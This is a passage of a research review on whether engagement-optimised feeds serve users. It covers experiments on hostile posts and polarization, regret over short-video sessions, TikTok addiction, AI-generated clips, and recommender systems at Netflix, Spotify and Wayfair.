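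Stray and colleagues found the reverse. People with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms over the previous two weeks, by 0.038 SD. The decline came mainly from two of the five rankings, the one that added news and the one that contradicted political stereotypes. The ranking that moved insults down did not lead to a significant decline, so these results don't show that people miss insults, though people may dislike what researchers put in their place. The researchers suggest that negative news is unpleasant to read, and that their rankings may have pushed out posts people cared about from accounts they followed. They also couldn't refine the rankings with users first, as a company would.

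The most surprising result comes from *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026). The researchers again hid toxic posts and comments, this time from a random group among 664 desktop users, and used standard questionnaires to measure symptoms of anxiety and depression. Symptoms were 0.15 SD worse in the group whose toxic content was hidden, and the share with at least moderate symptoms was about 12 percentage points higher. The researchers estimated the cost at about $158 per treated person.

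They point to two possible reasons. People with the cleaner feeds felt lonelier, perhaps because the extension removed parts of conversations they would otherwise have followed. They also rated their own morals less highly compared with other people's, perhaps because they saw fewer strangers behaving badly. Neither explanation is established, and a single study of 664 people could have found a large effect partly by chance. The new rankings in the much larger experiment by Stray and colleagues had no detectable effect on well-being, though they were also a milder change than hiding posts.

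These results are good evidence that a healthier feed won't necessarily feel better. Three of the four can be true together, since a post can make someone angry for a minute even if they enjoy the discussion around it all evening. The Bluesky result is harder to reconcile with the mental-health one, but enjoyment of a platform is different from symptoms of depression, and only the second experiment removed posts from discussions.

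### Harm to other people

Most research on harm beyond the reader concerns affective polarization, which is dislike of people who support the other party. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down, people's ratings of the other party rose by 2.1 degrees, and when they added hostile posts, ratings fell by 2.5 degrees. These effects did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats.

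Stray and colleagues tested five rankings, which on average narrowed the gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other by 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Some of the change came from people rating their own party lower. The two most effective rankings were one that added news and one that moved constructive posts up and insults down. The ranking that only moved constructive posts up had no significant effect on its own, although the data can't establish that it worked less well than the others.

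It is less certain that this prevents any harm. The rankings made people slightly more trusting of others in general, but did not measurably change their empathy for the other side or their support for political violence. Some political scientists also doubt that disliking the other party does much to weaken democratic norms. The experiments probably understate what a platform could achieve, though, because they did not change the feeds on people's phones, and a less hostile feed for one volunteer does not change what the volunteer's friends share or what politicians post. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives these as reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everybody. That is plausible, but no platform has yet tested it in public.

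There is more direct evidence that hostility spreads from one user to the next. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that participants in the 2022 experiment who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote posts that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote themselves. Their readers benefited without installing anything. Like the damage from election misinformation, this benefit would not show up in a platform's usual tests.

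Hostile feeds can also mislead people about each other. On Bluesky, users of the engagement-based feed overestimated how much people in their network disliked the other side. This harms both the users, who are misinformed, and the people they misjudge.

### Why the experiments disagree

Studies that changed the entire ranking, instead of targeting hostile posts, have generally found no effect on polarization. Gauthier and colleagues assigned 4,965 American X users to the platform's ranking or to a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranking raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their political opinions more conservative. It did not affect their well-being or how they felt about the two parties. Switching the ranking off did not reverse the change in opinions, apparently because people kept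 following the conservative activists it had shown them. An earlier study replaced the ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed and found no political effects.

A chronological feed removes some hostile posts, but it also changes many other things, and the effects may cancel out. The experiments that found less polarization changed specific kinds of post, and they used different definitions of hostility. A post full of swearing about a football match is toxic by the 2022 definition but would not have counted as hostile in the experiment on X. A politely worded argument for ignoring an election result might have counted in that experiment and still passed the toxicity filter.

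The methods of removal also differ. When a post moves down the feed, something else takes its place, but hiding a comment leaves a gap in a conversation. This may be why hiding posts reduced time on Facebook and apparently made people lonelier, while moving them down had no clear downside on X. Sample size also matters, because a one-week comparison between two groups of a few hundred people could easily miss an effect as small as 0.054 SD. The null result on engagement from X therefore does not contradict the 2022 experiment.

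### How far hostile content is like junk food

Hostile content fits the junk-food pattern best when it attacks the reader or the reader's side. Engagement-based ranking shows people more of it than they say they want, and some respond to it even though it makes them angry. Hateful posts probably fit the pattern too, since they attract clicks and seem to be worth less to readers than neutral posts. But hostile content increases engagement only modestly. The largest measured drop in time spent from hiding toxic posts was little more than a minute a day, and some X users stayed longer when their feeds were more constructive.

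Many readers want attacks on the other side and say so, which makes these attacks closer to salad than to junk food from the reader's point of view. The objection is that they harm other people, and better self-control among readers would not remove that objection. On present evidence, swearing does not fit the junk-food pattern at all, because people enjoy content with swearing more and seem to lose nothing.

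None of these experiments measured the net value of a visit, but the mental-health result suggests a possible conflict between the reader's interests and other people's. Hiding toxic posts may make other people's feeds more civil but leave the reader lonelier. If so, a platform that considered only the reader's wellbeing might have a reason to leave some of the hostility in.

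## Do people regret the short videos that hold them longest?

Watching too many pranks, recipes and dance clips mainly harms the viewer, who may lose time, sleep or concentration, whereas hostile posts can harm people who never read them. A platform can't tell from its records whether an evening of short videos was a welcome rest or a waste, so researchers have asked viewers directly and tested what happens when people cut back.

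### Regret after real sessions

In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week. When participants closed a social media app, they received a notification to rate, on seven-point scales, how much they regretted the session, how meaningful it had been, and whether they had stayed for more or less time than they intended. They rated 1,445 sessions. Half of these lasted less than 90 seconds, and the longest lasted almost two and a half hours.

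Regret averaged 3.80 on YouTube and 3.61 on TikTok, compared with 2.53 on X and 1.70 on LinkedIn. But TikTok, X, LinkedIn and three other apps had only 266 sessions between them, so one or two people could have produced some of the differences. The scores also don't measure regret about short videos specifically, because the researchers recorded only which app was open. A YouTube session could have been a string of short clips or a long lecture. In interviews, some participants did blame short videos. One had opened an app to look up something important, saw a screen of clips and stayed to watch them. Another wanted to switch off Instagram's short videos.

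The answers allow a direct test of whether people regret the sessions that hold them longest.

| Feature of the session | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Length | +0.20 |
| Staying longer than intended | +0.48 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.18 |

People regretted longer sessions only slightly more than shorter ones. Session length shared 4% of its variation with regret (the squared correlation), compared with 23% for overstaying. When Ahmed and colleagues estimated both effects together, the effect of length fell by half, while the effect of overstaying hardly changed.

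Watch time is a poor measure of harm, at least of the harm people notice themselves. Suppose a platform flagged the longer half of all sessions as probably regretted. If length and regret followed bell curves with a correlation of +0.20, about 56% of the flagged sessions would have above-average regret, compared with 50% if the platform flagged sessions at random. Flagging the half that most exceeded the user's intentions would raise this to about 66%, but a platform doesn't normally know those intentions.

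The two-self model suggests why overstaying predicts regret better than the length of a visit does. The length of a visit reflects both wanted and unwanted videos, whereas the time beyond what the user intended more closely reflects the unwanted ones. Someone who plans to watch videos for an hour, and does so, has had a long visit but has little to regret.

The figure of +0.48 may be too high, because participants answered both questions after the session. Someone who regretted a session may have decided only afterwards that they had meant to leave sooner. In the Danish experiment described earlier, teenagers who had to name a time limit in advance used little more than a quarter of it on average. The intentions people state beforehand may therefore differ a lot from the ones they remember.

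Regret also depended on what else the person could have been doing. It was about 0.3 points higher for sessions between midnight and 10 a.m., even after the researchers accounted for session length. It was also slightly higher when people came straight from a work app, although that difference could be due to chance. One interviewee felt the most regret "when I know that I'm avoiding a task at work". In the two-self model, the outside option is worth more in these cases.

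Regret correlated weakly with meaningfulness, so a session can have little meaning without being regretted. Participants rated sessions 3.15 on average for meaningfulness and 3.46 for regret, both below the middle of the scale. Much of their use was apparently neither meaningful to them nor regretted.

### Separating habit from temptation

The best-known estimate of unwanted use comes from the 2020 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who attributed 31% of social media use to self-control problems. They defined digital addiction as combining habit and temptation. Habit means that using an app more today makes a person want it more tomorrow. Temptation means using it more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone who practises the guitar every evening may have a habit without any temptation, while someone who overeats once a year at a wedding gives in to temptation without having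 a habit.

The experiment tested for each separately. The researchers tested for habit by paying people to cut down. After the payments ended, people still used their apps 19 fewer minutes a day over the next three weeks, and most of that reduction lasted for another three. Without habit, they should have returned to their old level of use as soon as the payments ended.

The optional time limits were one test for temptation. Of the people who could set them, 78% chose limits that constrained them and kept those limits to the end. In a second test, participants chose between the payment scheme and a fixed sum, and 24% said they valued the scheme more highly because they wanted an incentive to cut back.

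People saved 22 minutes a day with the limits, a direct measurement that serves as a cautious estimate of the effect of temptation alone. Allcott and colleagues added the effect of habit to reach their higher figure of 48 minutes, which also depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade.

Participants predicted correctly that cutting down would have a lasting effect, but they hardly acted on this. The researchers told them about the payments three weeks in advance. People who took their habits into account would have started cutting down early, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants' early reduction was only 12% of what the researchers' model predicted for such people.

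These results are partly out of date. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. It took place at the start of the pandemic, before short videos had spread across the other platforms, and the participants were volunteers with an average age of 34. In their 2026 review, Allcott and colleagues suggest that feeds of short videos may be among the most engaging features of social media. If these feeds are also more tempting, which doesn't necessarily follow, the 31% figure would be too low for today's feeds.

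### What happens when people cut back

If people don't want much of their own use, cutting back should leave them better off. In the 2020 experiment, people paid to cut down improved by 0.09 standard deviations on a measure of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Allcott and colleagues report similar gains of 0.09 and about 0.05 standard deviations from two experiments in which people left Facebook or Instagram for four or five weeks.

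The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's experiment is more recent and includes TikTok, which its teenage participants used for nearly two hours a day. A six-second wait before each visit cut TikTok use by 42%, and having to plan the length of each visit cut it by 39%. The teenagers remained as satisfied with social media as before, so the TikTok time they gave up was probably worth little to them. But whatever they did instead did not measurably improve their well-being.

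The Authority compared each group with its own first two weeks and had no group without an intervention, so other changes could explain part of the drop. This is less likely because a third group, which had to answer questions on every fifth visit, hardly changed its use.

In the waiting group, visits to social media fell by 59%, while the average visit became 40% longer. Presumably, the wait mainly discouraged brief visits that the teenagers had not really meant to make. A researcher who looked only at visit length would have concluded that the wait made the problem worse.

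*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports a more direct test of short videos, on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. For four weeks, some users received an incentive to switch off personalised recommendations and others received one to stop using the app. Afterwards, those who switched off personalisation used Douyin less than the control group, felt more efficient at work or study and had a lower opinion of the app. Those who quit showed no lasting change in use and reported worse mental health. The recommendations may therefore sustain heavy use more than the format does. The decline in mental health is hard to reconcile with the idea that such videos are simply bad for people, since some users apparently missed them.

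Limits that researchers impose work less well than limits people choose. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four trials with people under 30. In the first three, researchers asked participants who used social media for nearly three hours a day to cut down, generally to 30 minutes. Only 10% of the 346 people in those groups who provided later data kept to the limit for even one week. In the fourth trial, the limit was an hour and participants got daily reminders, but more than half never met it on a single day. Well-being did not improve in any of the trials, but so few people complied that the results are weak evidence about the effects of cutting back. In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, people chose their own limits and software enforced them.

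The UK government (2026) had similar trouble when it tested three kinds of restriction with 13- to 17-year-olds. Those limited to 15 minutes a day on each app broke the rules most often, and many found the limit too short for a real conversation. Research described in Herring (2025), *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage*, suggests that encouragement from platforms to cut back may even lead certain users to spend hours longer online.

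### What viewing records can show

Surveys can measure distress, which viewing records can't, but viewing records measure time more reliably. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) used both in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*. They asked 1,590 TikTok users about six signs of addiction, including withdrawal, relapse and conflict with other parts of life. They classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted, based either on these answers or on agreement with the statement "I consider myself addicted to TikTok". They then obtained viewing histories from 107 participants, covering 4.2 million video views.

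| | Less likely addicted | Highly likely addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | 50 minutes | 87 minutes |
| Average session | 8.1 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Average time between sessions | About 9 hours | 4 to 5 hours |
| Videos watched to the end | 29% | 29% |
| Viewing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. | 51% | 44% |

People with more signs of addiction returned to TikTok about twice as often but did not stay significantly longer each time. In the basic two-self model, temptation makes visits longer, because the reflective self decides when to open the app. These results fit better with the possibility that the impulsive self can open the app too. That would also explain why a six-second wait before each visit had such a large effect on the Danish teenagers.

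Yang and colleagues also used a computer model to identify the highly likely addicted users from their viewing alone, but it missed more than half of them. A platform that warned its heaviest users would therefore miss many people who feel addicted and bother others who don't. The study can't show that TikTok caused anyone's distress, since people may turn to it because they are already anxious or lonely. Only 7% of those surveyed contributed usable histories, so these 107 users may not be typical.

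Xu and colleagues, who found that the appeal of further videos rises for the first few minutes of a session, had records from many more people but no survey answers. They used an economic definition, under which a good is addictive if past consumption makes further consumption more rewarding. By this definition, short videos were more addictive than a feed that mixed text, images and video, and shopping recommendations were hardly addictive. But a detective novel could also meet the definition, because each chapter can make the next more gripping. Their score measures engagement, so a high score could reflect either compulsion or a good video.

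They also conclude that younger people are more prone to addiction, but this is doubtful. Their figures for young, middle-aged and older users (35.9%, 34.1% and 30.0%) add up to 100%, so they appear to show each group's share of the addicted users rather than the risk of addiction at each age.

Xu and colleagues then trained a language model to imitate viewers and showed it a more varied mix of videos. With this mix, appeal peaked at about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7. They recommend such variety to protect teenagers, but also suggest that platforms could use the same simulator to keep adults coming back without tiring them. A model of engagement can serve both purposes because it predicts how long people will watch, whether or not watching is good for them.

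Viewing can also grow over several months. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that *The Washington Post* and a group of researchers followed 800 American TikTok users. Light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 in five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. Habit could explain the increase, as could better recommendations as TikTok learned what people liked. Some increase is also likely in any group that starts with unusually low use, because people tend to return to their normal level after a quiet week.

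### Sleep and attention

The evidence of harm is more consistent for sleep than for attention. People in the regret study regretted night-time sessions more, and TikTok users with more signs of addiction did more of their viewing at night. In the Danish experiment, the time between a teenager's last use in the evening and first use the next day grew by about 15 minutes in the waiting group and 16 in the planning group. Many of the British teenagers also reported better sleep under restrictions. But the Danish experiment didn't measure sleep itself, and some people presumably scroll at night because they can't sleep.

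People often make stronger claims about attention than the evidence supports. Brown (2025), a journalist at *Reason* magazine, complains that some people assume short videos destroy the intellect and attention span. The Douyin experiment found no change in cognitive ability, whether people switched off personalisation or quit entirely. But in the 2020 experiment, people who used social media less reported better concentration. Both results are consistent with short videos distracting people only until they stop watching. Four weeks without the app is too short to rule out slower damage, or to show whether it would heal.

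### AI-generated clips

Generative AI has made short videos much cheaper to produce, and critics call the worst of them "slop". *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, by the video-editing company Kapwing, classed 59% of the videos in a new TikTok account's feed as slop. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* notes that this classification is subjective and that the count, from May 2026, covered 500 videos. Because TikTok has no viewing history for a new account, regular users may see a very different feed.

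People generally say they don't want more AI-generated content. In a survey cited in EMARKETER's *YouTube’s AI slop surge risks brand safety and viewer trust*, 49% of American adults said they would use social platforms less, or leave, if their feeds had more AI content. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of people thought AI-generated content would make social media worse for users.

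Some AI clips are nevertheless very popular. MPR News (2025) interviewed a creator whose AI videos had nearly 500 million views, although commenters accused him of making slop. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) suggests that rapid scene changes and vivid colours can make such clips hard to look away from. If so, they would be a clear example of junk food, because people would be spending a long time watching what they say they don't want.

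In a comparison of 47,288 matched pairs of viewings, people on average watched AI-generated videos for less time than human-made ones and were less likely to finish them. Creators who used AI still got about as many views in total because they posted many more videos, so a large number of views may reflect how much AI content there is more than how well it holds people. People also say they like AI clips less, so their stated preferences match their viewing. These averages could hide a minority of AI clips that are unusually hard to stop watching.

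*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) reviews research reporting that users generally want platforms to label AI content, and that engagement can fall when platforms do so. Some people may therefore be watching AI clips only because they don't realise the clips are AI-generated. If so, creators who want views have a reason not to disclose it.

### Rest, guilt and well-being

Regret can make short videos look worse than they are. Many people watch them to relax, and rest has value even if they forget the clips by the next day. In the 2020 experiment, about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones. Most thought their phones made their lives better, while 19% thought their phones made their lives worse.

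Regret may also reflect guilt. Someone who has often heard that scrolling is a waste of time may say they regret a half-hour of rest that did them good. The timing of the question matters too. Ahmed and colleagues cite research showing that people have more regret about things they did in the short term, and about things they failed to do in the long term. Asking right after a session may exaggerate regret about watching and miss a later regret about all the evenings spent the same way. A later section discusses whether a person's regret should settle the matter.

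Time spent is also a poor guide to well-being. In earlier research, the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority found no relation between how much time young people spent on social media and their general well-being, although those with more signs of addiction had lower well-being. Similarly, in the regret study, losing control of a session mattered more than its length. But unhappy people may find it harder to stop watching, so the Danish correlation doesn't show that losing control made anybody unhappy.

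Guilt probably can't explain all the regret. Participants in the 2020 experiment were willing to give up money for a tool that limited their own use, and most kept using the tool for twelve weeks. A person might pay a few dollars to feel less guilty, but would have less reason to keep a limit for three months if it only interrupted rest they valued.

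## For which content do enjoyment and value rise together?

Someone who regrets an evening of clips may feel differently about a film picked from a list or a podcast followed for a year. The case for salad-like content rests mainly on matching people with content that suits them. Tastes differ, and a large catalogue has something for almost everyone, but nobody has time to search all of it. If a recommender system finds a film that suits a viewer better, the viewer should enjoy it more, get more out of it and be more willing to watch another, so engagement, enjoyment and value would rise together.

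### Better matches on Netflix

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, estimated how much of this matching Netflix achieves. They modeled the daily viewing choices of two million users among about 7,000 titles, then simulated what the same users would watch under simpler systems.

| Replacement for Netflix's system | Change in viewing | Change in concentration on a few titles |
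|---|---|---|
| An older method of personalization | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

"Viewing" here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The older method, matrix factorization, infers tastes from patterns in who watched what, and Netflix relied on it about ten years ago. A list of hits does only slightly better than a random list, so most of the gain comes from giving different people different titles. To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment that made some kinds of title more prominent for about a million users at a time. The model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they did switch to.

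Prominence alone roughly triples the chance that an average Netflix user plays a recommended title. But the users who actually receive the recommendation are even more likely to play it. Zielnicki and colleagues compare these users with an average user who gets no recommendation, and attribute 51% of the difference to Netflix picking people who were more likely to watch anyway. Another 42% arises because those people also respond more strongly to the recommendation, and only 7% comes from the boost that anyone would get.

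These figures are consistent with good matching, but a system that was good at finding each person's weakness would produce them too. Someone who can't resist true crime would also respond strongly to a recommendation for it. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the benefit to users for a related reason. Their model captures the effect of a recommendation on what people choose, but the possible reasons for that effect have different implications for whether people benefit.

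In the experiment reported in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) tested better matching by comparing two groups drawn from 8.6 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender system unchanged, while the other received every improvement Netflix released. The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones, and viewing shifted in the same direction. The group with the improvements watched for 0.37% longer and tried 1.2% more titles. The gains are small because they reflect only two months of work on an already mature system.

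Aridor and colleagues explain the shift by a lack of data. When a system has only weak evidence that someone would like a lesser-known film, it recommends a hit instead. A better system can recognise the match from the same evidence. Very obscure titles gained little because they still have too few viewers to learn from.

Whether viewers benefit depends on how a recommendation affects them. In the model that Aridor and colleagues use, a viewer compares each title with doing something else, and a recommendation adds a fixed bonus to the title's appeal. Suppose the bonus is 2, doing something else is worth 0, and two viewers prefer a lesser-known film to the current hit.

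| | Worth of the hit | Worth of the film | Choice if Netflix recommends the hit | Choice if Netflix recommends the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | The hit | The film |
| Ben | −3 | −1 | Nothing | The film |

Ana gains 1 from the better recommendation, but she watches one title either way, so her gain doesn't show up in the number of plays. The extra play comes from Ben. In this model, all the extra viewing comes from people like him, because anyone who valued the film above the alternative would have watched something without the better recommendation. Ben is better off by 1 if the bonus represents the trouble of searching, which the recommendation spares him, but worse off by 1 if it represents only the pull of a large picture at the top of the screen. Aridor and colleagues favour the first reading, which is reasonable for a catalogue of thousands of titles, but the experiment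 can't distinguish between the two.

Netflix has some evidence of how people felt about what they watched. Subscribers with the improved system gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour (or to the end, for shorter ones). But the share of titles that got a thumbs-up fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for half an hour. Aridor and colleagues suspect the extra titles were marginal, since people generally give lower ratings to titles they try later. They could not tell whether viewers who switched titles ended up with something better. On average, then, titles suited viewers about as well as before, and people watched a little more. That is good for viewers only if the extra viewing was worth more than whatever it replaced.

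Some Netflix viewing depends on autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically, rather than on matching. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) describes an experiment with 76 American users. When they turned off autoplay, they watched less per day and had shorter sessions. The series were the same, so the extra viewing came from not having to decide whether to continue. That viewing could still be worthwhile, and users disagreed about whether autoplay was worth having. In interviews reported in UChicago News' *Does Netflix chill our free will?*, most Netflix users said they watched to escape or to manage their mood, often starting out bored, exhausted or unhappy. Relief from a bad mood has value, but a tired person may also be less inclined to decide when to stop.

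### What shoppers do after they choose

Online shops can observe whether customers return a product, which streaming services mostly can't. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports a two-year experiment with 9 million customers of Wayfair, an American furniture retailer. One group saw products ranked based on their own browsing, and the other saw bestsellers first. Customers who saw the personalized ranking were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category.

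Returns reflect people's considered judgement better than clicks do, because a person who keeps a chair has usually sat in it. They are still an imperfect measure, because people also keep disappointing furniture to avoid repacking it. Korganbekova and Zuber also used a model of how people search to estimate the benefit to consumers in money. They calculate that the benefit would fall from $25 to $20 if a browser erased shoppers' histories after seven days of inactivity, because the shop would have less information about what to show them.

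Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, asked whether a retailer's own interests undermine the benefit of personalization. In another large field experiment, personalized rankings led shoppers to search more and buy more than a bestseller list did. The researchers then inferred the retailer's goals from its rankings. The retailer gave some weight to profit, but personalization still substantially increased consumer surplus, which is how much more a purchase is worth to the buyer than its price. They suggest that retailers may serve customers well to keep them.

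This is the most direct estimate of benefit for any of these rankings, but it relies on revealed preference. Donnelly and colleagues infer what a product is worth to shoppers from what they search for and buy. That inference is fairly safe for a sofa, which people compare with others and pay for, but much less safe for the next clip in a feed. Even in shopping, the benefit can disappear. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) finds that personalized hotel rankings help travellers as long as prices stay the same, but that the effect on welfare turns negative once sellers adjust their prices. Netflix viewers don't face this problem from one film to the next because they pay a flat fee.

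### Predicting return instead of the next click

Spotify has gone further than most companies in changing what its recommender system predicts. Its older method for recommending podcasts estimated how likely a user was to start listening to a show. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, added a second prediction, the number of days on which the user would come back to the show over roughly the next two months. They call the two parts "clickiness" and "stickiness", and combine them as follows:

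score = chance of a first listen × (1 + expected days of return)

The 1 is the day of the first listen, so the score is the expected number of days of listening from a recommendation. In an invented example, the two rules lead to recommending different shows.

| Podcast | Chance of a first listen | Expected days of return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity interviews | 20% | 1 | 0.4 |
| History series | 10% | 9 | 1.0 |

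The older rule would recommend the interviews because twice as many people would try them, while the newer one would recommend the history series. The difference matters because most first listens don't lead to regular listening. In the records used for *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), a later study at Spotify, people who discovered a podcast listened to it on an average of only about three of the first 60 days, including the first.

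In the first live test, each user received one podcast recommendation on the home screen, and Spotify then followed their listening for 60 days. For 63% of users, the recommended podcast depended on which rule the system used. Among these users, the new rule reduced first listens but increased time spent on the recommended show by 81% and the number of days with any listening by 32%. The median user's listening time rose by a similar proportion, so the result was not due to a few enthusiasts.

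A second test lasted nine weeks and changed the order of a whole row of suggestions. By the eighth week, users were spending 1.7% more time on podcasts overall. This is much less than 81% because it counts all their podcast listening, including shows they already followed. Also, 5.4% more people made a "lasting" discovery, meaning a new show they played on at least three days and for at least two hours in total. The gain built up over several weeks, so a company that looked only at the first few days would have underestimated it.

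However, Spotify has to wait 60 days to learn whether people return to a new show. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by updating the prediction as each day's listening came in. In a live test, this led to over 50% more days of listening per recommendation of a recently released show. In their simulations, a system that learned only from whether people came back the next day kept making poor choices, even though a next-day return seems like a sign of a lasting habit. A platform that measures retention over too short a period can therefore be misled in much the same way as one that tracks clicks.

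### Does coming back mean it was worth it?

Maystre and colleagues say they aim for long-term satisfaction, but they measure listening. Companies often treat the two as nearly the same in their papers. Zielnicki and colleagues also write that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers, though they avoid putting a figure on that benefit.

Returning to a show is a better sign of value than a long session. A listener who returns on nine separate days has had nine chances to do something else, many of them when no episode was already playing. In the two-self model, the reflective self has far more influence over those choices than it has in the middle of a visit. A person who goes back after a week also remembers what the last episode was like.

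However, habit can also bring people back, so repeat use alone doesn't show that content is good for them. Maystre and colleagues say they want to help people form "listening habits", and their system may recommend a show again after the first listen, so some listeners may return because of the new recommendation. Allcott and colleagues found that habit sustains some social media use, and the TikTok users with the most signs of addiction came back most often.

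Podcasts probably deserve more benefit of the doubt than TikTok. Many people listen while driving or washing up, when they could do little else of value, so an extra half-hour displaces less than it would in bed at midnight. This depends on how people use podcasts, which can't be inferred from the number of days on which they return.

### When less of a tempting thing raises engagement

A Facebook experiment offers a different kind of evidence because it removed something people had been watching. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) were concerned about a loop in which a user watches a few videos of one kind, the system shows more of them, and the user's taste shifts towards them in response. In their simulations, a slight initial preference was enough to start this loop. Even when problematic items made up only 0.1% of the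 catalogue, a user drawn to them was shown more and more.

The experiment concerned videos that probably contained borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. According to the full paper, *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, the researchers identified users who, in a given week, saw such videos over 25% of the time. For about 37,000 of these users, they multiplied each such video's score by 0.1, so that it appeared only if its original score was far above those of other videos. A control group of the same size kept the normal ranking. Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less borderline content, and its members liked, commented and otherwise interacted more.

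Bhagat and colleagues give the increase in overall engagement as 2%, but the figure in the full paper is "up to 2%", which could mean that the increase was usually smaller. Either way, the ranking had been showing these users so much of what they responded to that they engaged less overall. A system that scores videos one at a time can easily make this mistake, because the tenth similar video in a row may be less welcome than the first, even if each looks promising on its own.

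The researchers conclude that the change improved people's experience, but they don't report asking anyone whether it did. Interactions could also have risen because people who watch near-naked dancers may not want to like or comment on the videos where friends might notice. Replacing those videos with almost anything else could then produce more likes. A rise in watch time would have been more convincing. The result does show that a platform can sometimes cut back on tempting content without losing engagement, at least among the heaviest viewers of it. We can infer little from it about people who see such videos occasionally and enjoy them.

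### Lessons and serious films

Educational videos seem to be the safest example of content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more enjoyable. Students who enjoy learning tend to do better academically, with a correlation of +0.27 in a 2021 meta-analysis by Jesús Camacho-Morles and colleagues. Part of that correlation may arise because people enjoy what they are good at.

A correlation between enjoyment and learning across students doesn't imply that the more enjoyable of two lessons will teach more. Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard tested this in 2019 with physics students. Each student attended one class taught as a polished lecture and another in which students worked on problems in groups before the instructor explained the answers. Students scored higher on tests given straight after the classes with group work, but they enjoyed the lectures more and felt they had learned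 more from them. They seem to have mistaken the ease of following a fluent explanation for understanding.

Entertaining additions can have a similar effect. In experiments published in 1998, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer gave students a text on how lightning forms. When the text included exciting but irrelevant material about lightning, students remembered fewer of the main points and were worse at applying them. A video can therefore raise both enjoyment and learning by making its subject more interesting, but additions that only make it more fun to watch, such as a science presenter's unrelated jokes, may reduce how much people learn.

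A platform would struggle to tell these apart even if it asked viewers, because viewers may misjudge how much they learned, as the Harvard students did. A student who saw the test results might well change their mind about the lecture, but people are rarely tested on what they learned from a video about black holes.

Viewers can also value a film that they don't enjoy much. The media researchers Mary Beth Oliver and Anne Bartsch distinguish enjoying a film from appreciating it, which means finding it moving or thought-provoking. They found that audiences rate appreciation separately from fun, so a bleak war film can score low on fun and high on appreciation. A viewer may be glad to have seen such a film but still have put off starting it, like the researcher who kept *Lawrence of Arabia* for four months. The predicted chance that a viewer will click on such a film tonight is therefore likely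 to understate its value to them, and their enjoyment of the first ten minutes may also be a poor guide.

### What the favourable cases have in common

The most favourable evidence that enjoyment and value rise together comes from situations where people choose deliberately, such as comparing sofas before buying one, picking a Netflix title from a screen, or returning to a podcast days later. The drama viewers in Bao's study showed that paying is not enough by itself. A pause between wanting something and getting it seems to help, if it is long enough for people to reflect.

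Long items provide such pauses, but they also make each lapse longer. In two hours of half-minute clips, a viewer might carry on without deciding to at about 240 points, whereas a two-hour film starts only once. In the two-self model, moreishness of 0.5 leads to one unwanted item per visit on average. That item takes half a minute if it is a clip and 50 minutes if it is an episode of a series. Length therefore helps only if people decide to start each item, and autoplay removes that decision.

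People must also be able to judge what they got. A customer can tell whether a chair is comfortable, and a listener can usually tell after a few episodes whether a podcast is any good. They can act on that judgement next time, so their later choices are more informative than their first. Students are less able to judge what they got, as are people who rely on a medical video they can't check.

Matching viewers to items can help only where the items differ mainly in whom they suit. If one viewer loves Korean thrillers and another loves baking contests, a system that gives each more of what they choose will usually serve both. A film library falls outside the safety theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues because its titles differ enormously in value to any one person. Engagement can still be a good guide there if the titles that hold a viewer longest also suit that viewer best. Where items differ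 mainly in how hard they are to stop, the same system will learn to recommend the hardest ones to stop. A baking contest that ends every episode on a cliffhanger may both suit its viewer and be hard to stop.

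## How can a platform tell the two kinds apart?

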